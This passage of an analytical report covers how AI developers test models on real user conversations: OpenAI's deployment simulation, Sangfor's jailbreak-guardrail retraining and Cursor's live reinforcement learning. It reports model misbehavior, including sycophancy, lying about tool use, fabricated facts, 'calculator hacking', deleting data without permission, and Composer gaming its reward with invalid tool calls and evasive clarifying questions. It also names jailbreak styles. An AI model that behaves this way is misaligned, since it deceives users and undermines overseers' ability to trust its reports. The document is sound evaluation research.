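A user who likes a flattering answer today may regret following it next month. A rating given later could reflect that regret. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction. Later in 2025, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

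A later measure does not help if it also rewards flattery. HH did better than the other candidates on daily return as well as on immediate preference. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users whose share of heart reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a test based on return visits would often give the same result as one based on reactions.

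The return rate also has commercial value, so it is hard for a company to treat it as a neutral check. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A better delayed outcome is one that flattery cannot improve, such as whether a customer received the refund or whether the code still worked a week later. These outcomes arrive slowly and depend on many things besides the chatbot's answer. Many conversations, including most about personal problems, have no outcome that a company could observe.

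### Behavior tests that can stop a launch

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, which it did, and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of prompts, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, which measured sycophancy directly rather than whether users liked the model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

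In October 2025 OpenAI released an update it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts, and added more test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Publishing its scores on these tests shows that the company runs them, but whether a bad score would stop a launch depends on where the company sets the limit and who can overrule it.

OpenAI acknowledges that a behavior test catches only the faults its designers thought to test for. Such a test could also miss behavior aimed at a small group, like the 2% of users in the 2024 experiment, unless the designers deliberately include enough conversations with people in that group.

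OpenAI did not promise to stop training on user feedback, and it later used such feedback to train part of GPT-5. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI continuously trained the router on users' preferences and on when they switched models, but also on measured correctness, which doesn't improve just because users like an answer.

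## OpenAI's deployment simulation: safety tests made from user conversations

OpenAI launched the faulty GPT-4o update largely because users liked its replies. In June 2026 the company published a launch test called deployment simulation, which also uses real conversations but counts how often the replies break specific rules instead of relying on users' ratings. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often new versions of GPT-5 would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, so OpenAI was also allowed to train on them.

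### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps the conversation prefix for each.
2. The new model, called the candidate, writes the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking, and the team adds any important ones to its list.
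4. The team fixes the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Each simulated conversation ends after one reply, so the test can miss faults that develop as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The test also works only for faults that occur in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

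Williams and colleagues measured how realistic the simulation was by asking GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labeled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models, all of them "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

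| Model in use | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | 700,000 |

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. For those nine, it could also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

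The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, which it says was before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was already out by then, but the team did not look at the live results until April 21.

OpenAI had already published early estimates in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. The company estimated that about 47 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, and expected the live rate to be lower because ChatGPT has other safeguards that the test left out. Williams and colleagues later measured a live rate of 63 in 100,000. The simulation had changed by then, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

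### Predicting which faults would become more common

Before a launch, a developer most needs to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already uses for launch decisions. The test uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories.

Nine categories across three launches give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). In a shorter forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute these percentages to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4.

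The difference between the tests is smaller than it looks from the percentages. They gave different results in five of the 13 cases, and three of those concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts was right nine times and deployment simulation eight times.

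Still, random prompts should work better in principle, because a set of old failures is a poor guide to ordinary use. For example, GPT-5.1 failed on more of the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing than GPT-5 did, yet the rate in live use fell from 35 to 20 in 100,000. A fixed set is also prone to selection leakage if a developer uses it to choose between many versions, whereas deployment simulation can draw new conversations for each launch.

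### Forecasts that assume nothing will change

The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat this baseline, but for GPT-5.4 it did not do so overall.

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live result. If the forecast rate is p and the live sample of N replies contains K failures, the loss is:

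loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Deployment simulation had a lower (better) loss than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
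| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they increased. These two results almost cancel out in the average loss, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what remains.

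OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. But in the published figures for GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast also gives a median error of about 1.5, because many rates changed little between the two models.

The simulation was more useful where rates changed more. Its forecasts were closer to the actual rates than the previous rates were in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer cannot know before a launch which categories will change that much, so a forecast of a large change could be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

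Williams and colleagues had also registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would estimate rates better than Challenging Prompts. Challenging Prompts does not measure live rates directly, so for each category they fitted a line relating its scores to the live rates of three earlier models. After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, they found a mistake in these estimates. Correcting it improved the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the simulation then did better in six of the nine categories, down from eight.

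To test whether such a lead could be luck, the researchers considered all 512 ways of assigning a plus or minus sign to the nine differences in loss. Before the correction, 3 of the 512 gave an average at least as favorable to the simulation as the actual average. After the correction, 24 did (4.7%). This is just under the usual 5% limit, but they warn against treating the result as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcome.

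### The miss on calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in these ChatGPT deployments. When the team later applied its audit to a simulated GPT-5.1 launch, the audit detected the behavior. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

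The same behavior caused the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a sharp drop, but the rate more than tripled.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on the earlier GPT-5.2 conversations. This gives three rates to compare:

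- The rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes is the forecast.
- The rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes shows what the simulation would have predicted with conversations from the right period.
- The live GPT-5.4 rate is the result that the forecast was meant to match.

Any difference between the last two comes mainly from the simulated environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The researchers attribute the difference between the first two to changes in the conversations. They calculate that a perfect environment would have reduced the largest error in any category to a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error.

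The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The imitation worked much better when that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, records of other tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. Without these aids, a judge asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With them, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the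 50% expected from guessing.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't run this test on ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

The team replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a surprisingly good result for such old conversations.

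In a companion post, Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat works well for only some faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in live use. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so they offer few chances to observe an agent working.

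Outsiders also usually lack access to a model's chain of thought. Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat test without showing the grader the chain of thought, and the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias.

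Using WildChat does not rule out overlap with training data, because the dataset is public and any developer could have trained on it. Neither publication states whether OpenAI did.

### Whether GPT-5.4 had trained on the test conversations

The ChatGPT conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. This rule follows the users' settings, but it also means that the test drew on people whose chats OpenAI could include in its training data. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, employees' chats, and Codex traffic. They also excluded API and ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, which OpenAI does not train on by default.

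In the system card, OpenAI lists information from users among the sources of GPT-5.4's training data. This leaves open whether that data included any of the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations.

Williams and colleagues do not say, in either the June or the July version of the paper, whether they kept test conversations out of the candidate's training data. In the main text and seven appendices, they do not report removing test conversations from that data, searching for duplicates, or choosing dates after the candidate's training cutoff. They also do not report any overlap. Their phrase "held-out production measurements" refers to live results that the team had not yet looked at, not to conversations kept out of training.

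In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI discloses overlap between training and test data for two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. OpenAI explains that both tests are "splits of the data we used for training" and do not show how well the model would resist new attacks. The card's account of deployment simulation has no comparable statement about the replayed conversations. OpenAI may have kept those conversations separate from the training data without mentioning it, may not have checked for overlap, or may have thought the overlap too small to matter.

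The dates give some evidence of whether the conversations could also have been used for training. The GPT-5.2 conversations run from mid-December to January 31, about five weeks before GPT-5.4's release. Without GPT-5.4's cutoff for user conversations, an outsider cannot tell how many of them came too late to be used in training it. For GPT-5.2's launch, the GPT-5.1 conversations all date from the month before release, so more of them probably came too late for training.

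Overlap could also bias the forecast in either direction. If OpenAI had fine-tuned the candidate on a test conversation with a corrected reply, the candidate would probably do better on that conversation than on a new one. Fine-tuning on the original, faulty reply could have led it to repeat the fault.

### What traffic from after release can show

Conversations that take place after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, as long as the developer does not update the model during the measurement period, which lasted two weeks for GPT-5.4. The live rate is therefore free of item overlap, as is the rate measured when GPT-5.4 replays prefixes from its own deployment.

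Comparing this second rate with the forecast cannot separate any effect of overlap from changes in how people use ChatGPT. The same model writes both sets of replies in the same simulated environment, and only the conversations differ. However, the GPT-5.4 prefixes are both later and certain to be unseen, while the GPT-5.2 prefixes are earlier and may include some that the model trained on. This limitation is an inference from the study's design. Williams and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the rates to the change in conversations and do not discuss overlap.

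The two effects could also cancel out. Suppose a candidate would fail on 100 in 100,000 of the older prefixes if it had trained on none of them. It has trained on a fifth of them and never fails on those, so the measured rate is 80 in 100,000. After release, users happen to ask fewer risky questions, and the rate on the new prefixes is also 80 in 100,000. The forecast matches the new rate exactly, even though training on test items lowered the measured rate on the older prefixes by 20%.

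Even without such a coincidence, the check can detect only very large overlap. If a model never fails on prefixes it has trained on, and these make up a share s of the test, the measured rate is too low by this factor:

error factor = 1 / (1 − s)

An overlap of 20% would produce an error factor of 1.25, which would be too small to notice among errors with a median factor of 1.5. Overlap could produce the largest remaining error in the study, a factor of about 2.5, only if the model had trained on 60% of the prefixes. If OpenAI trains on only a small share of the conversations it is allowed to use, exact overlap would have almost no effect. Near-duplicates could have a larger effect, because many people ask for similar things.

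A developer could separate the effect of changes in usage from the effect of overlap with training data by also replaying both sets of prefixes with the older model, GPT-5.2. It cannot have trained on either set, because both postdate its release. If its failure rate fell from 150 on the earlier prefixes to 120 on the later ones, that would suggest that changes in usage cut failures by a fifth. If GPT-5.4 responded to the new usage in the same way, its rate should also have fallen by a fifth, from 80 to 64. A rate of 80 on both sets would suggest that GPT-5.4's rate on the earlier prefixes was too low.

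This comparison would still need careful interpretation because the two models might respond differently to the same change in usage. The later prefixes also contain GPT-5.4's own replies, which GPT-5.2 would have to continue. If OpenAI has the necessary training records, it could test this more directly by comparing GPT-5.4's failure rates on seen and unseen conversations from the same week.

Live traffic can also help detect selection leakage. OpenAI says it has used deployment simulation during development to find blind spots and decide on mitigations. If a team keeps revising a candidate until it does well on one set of prefixes, the final forecast will tend to be lower than the live rate. A change in usage could hide this effect or produce a similar gap.

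The check uses the same graders before and after release, so it cannot reveal whether they were also used in training. If OpenAI had used these graders to reward GPT-5.4 during training, the model might have learned to avoid replies that they flag while still making mistakes that they overlook. The forecast and the live rate would then both be too low, but they could still agree closely. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, and do not report whether OpenAI also trained with them. Human reviewers reading a sample of the live replies would provide an independent check.

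### Two models on the same tasks

OpenAI later used the method to compare two models on the same tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes replaying 54,218 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex with both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's.

Both models received the same tasks, so a change in usage cannot explain the difference. Training overlap could explain it if one model had trained on more of the tasks than the other. Astra is the newer model and may have had a later training cutoff. If so, more of the tasks would have been available for its training. In its account of this test, OpenAI does not give the dates of the tasks or say whether either model had trained on them. It does say that it built two other tests in the same report after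 Astra's training had ended.

The models may also have differed in how often they suspected a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI removed all tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Its advantage therefore does not seem to depend on stated suspicion, although a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

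### Using the most recent conversations

For the GPT-5.4 forecast, Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2 conversations from more than seven weeks. A long period gives broader coverage and makes the sample less dependent on unusual weeks. They later found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this. The researchers still think using only the most recent conversations might have made the forecast more accurate.

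Recent conversations are also the least likely to have entered the candidate's training data. Switching to them may therefore improve a developer's forecast both because they match current usage more closely and because they overlap less with the training data, and the developer could not tell from the improvement alone which one mattered. There are also fewer recent conversations to sample. A fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 replies would appear only about twice in a sample of 200,000, so a developer who wants to forecast rare faults from a single week needs a product with heavy traffic.

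## Systems retrained on live traffic: a security guardrail and a coding assistant

Some developers now retrain so often that a conversation can become training data within hours. The Chinese security company Sangfor uses a small model, called a guardrail, to screen chatbot traffic, and retrains it on each new kind of threat it misses. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, retrains a coding model on how programmers respond to it. Both companies also take test cases from real use of their products.

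### From a missed attack to a new guardrail

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the system that has updated Sangfor's guardrail since April 2026. Some of the threats it handles are jailbreaks, which put a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese or a set of equations. Others are harmful topics that the guardrail never trained on, expressed in ordinary language. One example is advice to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. Each update has four steps:

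1. Sangfor's security staff confirm the threat, write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples. They learn of jailbreaks from clients, their own attack exercises and published research. They learn of new topics mainly from customers, but a program also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations that differ from the training data.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training conversations, half harmful and half harmless. For a jailbreak, they work out the rewriting rules behind the examples and apply them to requests from a stored pool. For a new topic, they imitate the examples and add harmless conversations about the same subject.
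3. The system checks the labels and runs the current guardrail eight times on each conversation. It keeps every conversation that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the rest.
4. The system trains a fresh model on the old and new data together and computes its F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The new version can go live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the system generates new data. In all other cases it first tries a round of reinforcement learning.

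An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It took 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. From April to June the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

### How Sangfor separated training and test cases

Ming and colleagues report results for six of the 15 threats. For each, they drew a test set from production traffic after setting aside the 30 or more examples that had served as models for the training data. Staff wrote extra harmless cases where the traffic contained too few. The new training conversations are also synthetic, while the attacks in the test are real. This rules out the simplest form of item overlap, copying a missed attack into both sets.

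Near-duplicates are harder to rule out. Ming and colleagues do not report searching for them, or splitting the cases by customer or date. Suppose one person sends a chatbot 200 versions of a question about betting on dice. Thirty become examples for the language models to imitate, and the other 170 go into the test. Some imitations will probably closely resemble test cases, even though no record appears in both sets. The risk is greater for new topics than for jailbreaks, because the language models imitate the topic examples directly.

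The table gives the F1 scores on the six sets from production traffic.

| Threat | Harmful / harmless cases | Last version before training on the threat | First version after | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 1,039 / 898 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 2,034 / 1,795 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
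| Help with gambling | 357 / 399 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 1,260 / 643 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 413 / 497 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The final scores may also include some selection leakage. Ming and colleagues describe no separate validation set, so Sangfor probably applied its 95-point limit to these same scores. In two of the six rounds, the first attempt fell short, with 92.7 on classical Chinese and 93.5 on role-play, and the system trained the model further until it passed. There were few attempts and most of the test sets were large, so luck can explain little of the improvement. The test set for dangerous safety advice has only 184 cases, though, and its score of 99.2 reflects two mistakes.

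It is also unclear how well the sets represent real traffic. Ming and colleagues describe the harmful cases as ones the guardrail let through, but the original version caught 97.4% of those in the role-play set. The sets must therefore include attacks the guardrail could already detect, and Ming and colleagues do not report their share.

The team built three more test sets from published attacks. The final version scored 94.0 on CC-BOS, which uses classical Chinese, 97.1 on DeepInception, which uses role-play, and 92.4 on LogicBreak, which uses symbolic logic. The original version had scored 74.8, 82.2 and 71.5. These sets contain only harmful cases, so the guardrail cannot raise a false alarm, and F1 comes out higher than the share of attacks it catches. With F1 written as a fraction, that share is:

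share caught = F1 / (2 − F1)

The final version therefore caught about 89% of the CC-BOS attacks, 94% of the DeepInception attacks and 86% of the LogicBreak attacks. The LogicBreak result is a large improvement on the original version, which caught only 56%.

These attacks use other researchers' methods, so the results are better evidence of generalization than the scores on Sangfor's own traffic. But they are not fully independent, because Sangfor made the CC-BOS and LogicBreak sets by applying the published methods to harmful requests, and Ming and colleagues do not state whether those requests came from the pool used for training.

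### A coding model updated every five hours

Cursor learns from ordinary use as well as from failures. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The posts about its training method predate the change.

Cursor first used this method for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. According to a ZenML summary, one new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and benefited from having fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. The higher acceptance rate alone could make this benefit look larger.

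*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs the updated model on a set of tests to check for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. Because the cycle is short, the model learns almost entirely from responses to its current behavior rather than an older version's.

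Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes, but they do not list the user actions that earn a reward. They also report A/B results for Composer 1.5, in which the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are launch measurements, and Cursor does not state whether it also trains on them. If it does, they have the same weakness as the thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update.

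The post describes two ways Composer earned reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding sessions that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

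Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which a programmer will quickly notice. But a clarifying question is often reasonable, so a user who sees only one session may not recognize the pattern. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring.

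### CursorBench and the leaked codebase

The tests before each release include CursorBench, a benchmark made from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) explains that a tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives the company a task and a known solution. Many tasks come from Cursor's private codebase, to reduce the risk that models have seen them in training. Cursor also refreshes the benchmark every few months and runs controlled tests on live traffic.

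Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) goes further, claiming that using these sessions completely avoids contamination from training data. A private codebase keeps tasks out of other companies' training data, but Cursor still has to keep them out of its own. In July 2026 Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that this training had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase.

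Cursor acknowledged that the leak gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, said the exact impact was unclear, and left the score out of the announcement. It also removed the data for future models. The likely size of the advantage depends on the snapshot's date, which Cursor did not give. A snapshot taken after the engineers finished the benchmark tasks would contain the solutions, while an older one would contain only the surrounding code. Cursor later published scores for its own models on a new version of the benchmark, CursorBench 4.0, including 46.3% for Grok 4.7 (*Introducing Grok 4.7*).

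Even without a leak, Composer's training and CursorBench have much in common. Cursor chose Composer 2's base model, Kimi K2.5, partly by how well the candidates predicted the company's internal code. It then trained the model in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions. Composer 2 outscored Kimi K2.5 by 25.3 points on CursorBench, but by only 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public coding benchmarks. The larger gain on CursorBench could reflect source overlap, or it could reflect that Kimi K2.5 had the most room to improve there, since CursorBench was its lowest score of the three.

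Repeated testing is another concern, because at one candidate every five hours, Cursor could run the same benchmark more than 400 times in three months. Selection leakage should build up slowly if Cursor uses the benchmark only to reject bad candidates, but Cursor also tracked CursorBench scores while training Composer 2. Refreshing the tasks limits the problem but makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench 3 but 52.2% on version 3.1, for which Cursor added new kinds of problems and changed some of the grading.

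In their post, Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor keeps test sessions separate from training sessions. Cursor's engineers use the product whose sessions feed the live training, so the same session could in principle supply both a reward and a benchmark task. They also do not say how large a drop in score would block a release.

### Whether to train on every known failure

Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot gives dangerous advice about gas leaks. If it keeps those conversations out of training to use them as a clean test, the chatbot may continue to give the advice, and someone could be hurt. One could therefore argue that a developer should train on every failure it knows about, because testing is meant to protect users and an accurate failure rate does not help someone with a gas leak. The argument is strongest for the most dangerous failures, which are also the ones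 a developer most wants to measure.

The developer should repair the failure, but a repair seldom requires training on every known case. The developer can train on some cases and keep others of the same type for testing. Sangfor needed only about 30 examples of dangerous safety advice to generate its training data, and had 128 other harmful cases for the test. Users lose the extra protection that training on the reserved cases would have added, but this loss is probably small when the developer already has many similar cases.

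For example, an online shop finds 100 conversations in which its assistant gave away another customer's address. It fine-tunes the assistant on corrected versions of 60 of them and reserves the other 40 for evaluation. It also makes sure that none of the 40 is a near-duplicate of any of the 60.

| Conversations | Failures after training | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 used in training | 0 | 0% |
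| 40 reserved | 6 | 15% |
| All 100 | 6 | 6% |

The 60 repaired conversations now serve as a regression test. If the system fails one of them after a later update, that is a clear warning that the update undid the repair. Passing them is not evidence about how the system will handle new conversations. For those, the best estimate of the failure rate is 15%, with a range of about 7% to 29% because the sample is small. The combined rate of 6% is misleading, and the shop could lower it further just by moving more conversations into training.

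Sangfor's limit on lost points also works as a regression test. It uses held-out cases from earlier threats, so it can show whether the guardrail still handles cases it never trained on. But the system compares each candidate only with the version before it, so three successive losses of 4 points would all pass, for a total loss of 12. In practice the losses were small. The classical Chinese score fell from 96.7 to 95.2 over three updates and then recovered.

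Fixing known failures can also make a model worse at handling problems it has not trained on. In the round that added role-play, reinforcement learning raised Sangfor's scores on all five threats already in training. But the score on mathematical notation, which the guardrail had not yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This is a single case, but a developer who ran only regression tests would have missed the drop.

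The shop's engineers should fix the six remaining failures as well, but those six conversations then belong in the regression test. Selection leakage also makes the other 34 less useful as a test of new versions, so the shop needs fresh cases of the same type for its next estimate.

Splitting works poorly when a failure is very rare. With only three known cases, a developer should probably train on all of them and block similar replies with a filter in the meantime. People who haven't seen the training data can then write new test cases. Until new cases appear in deployment, the developer can report that it has repaired the three cases, but it has no reliable estimate of how often the failure still occurs.

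### Scoring each batch before training on it

A system that retrains continually can get fresh test cases from its own traffic. In test-then-train evaluation, the developer scores the current version on each new batch of traffic before training on any of it. Each case can test new behavior and then become training data, so the developer doesn't have to withhold it for long.

Suppose a guardrail receives 1,000 attacks a month. The developer tests version 1 on the June attacks, trains version 2 on them, tests version 2 on the July attacks, and so on.

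| Batch | Version tested | Missed before training on the batch | Missed by the next version, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1 | 200 (20%) | 10 (1%) |
| July | 2 | 150 (15%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| August | 3 | 120 (12%) | 6 (0.6%) |

The third column estimates how well each version handles new traffic, and the last column gives the results of a regression test. The developer should not advertise version 4 with the 0.6% figure, because version 4 was trained on the August attacks. September's traffic will provide the first estimate of how well it handles new traffic.

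Ming and colleagues' scores can be read this way, although they do not present them like this. The guardrail's F1 on the six threats averaged 64 just before it was trained on each one and 98 just after. Sangfor chose these threats because they were getting past the guardrail, so 64 underestimates its performance on ordinary traffic. But 64 is a better guide than 98 to how the guardrail will do on the next threat that staff have to add. Neither figure covers attacks that nobody noticed, because those never enter a batch.

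When attacks repeat, test-then-train evaluation can make a guardrail appear to be getting better at recognizing new attacks when it has only learned to stop old ones. In the example, the miss rate falls from 20% to 12%. Suppose that 250 of the July attacks are reworded copies of June attacks, that 400 of the August attacks are copies from the two earlier months, and that the guardrail catches all the copies. It then misses 150 of the 750 new attacks in July and 120 of the 600 in August. The miss rate on new attacks is 20% in both months, so the overall rate fell only because the guardrail caught the copies.

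The 12% is still the correct share of all August attacks that got through, and a customer may care most about that figure. But it is the wrong figure for predicting what will happen when attackers change their methods. The developer should report the miss rate for new attacks separately, which requires deciding which attacks are variants of earlier ones.

Repeated users cause a similar problem. A programmer who works on a bug with Composer in the morning may return to it in the afternoon, after Cursor has trained a new version on the morning session. The new version may do better because it has learned something about that programmer's code. Scoring the afternoon sessions before training on them would not remove this advantage, so the score could overstate how well the model would work for a company that starts using Cursor the next day. To estimate performance for new customers, Cursor would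 need a separate score for users and codebases that had contributed nothing to earlier training.

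## How to split logs by time, user and content

A developer who wants a score for users who contributed nothing to training has to split the logs before training starts. Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, faced this problem well before ChatGPT and have measured what goes wrong when the split ignores dates.

### Lessons from recommender systems

A recommender system learns from records of what people watched, bought or reviewed. Researchers often test one by hiding each user's last choice, training on everything else and having the system predict the hidden choice. This method, called leave-one-out, is less fair than it looks because the training data includes choices other people made after the hidden one. If Anna rated her last film in 2015, the training data may include ratings of 2019 films by people with similar tastes.

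Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, using ten years of data from each of four sources: MovieLens film ratings, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of music and of electronics. The test was to predict the final choices of users who stopped in year 5. They trained four common models (BPR, NeuMF, SASRec and LightGCN) on data up to the end of year 5, then added years 6 to 10 one at a time, keeping the test the same.

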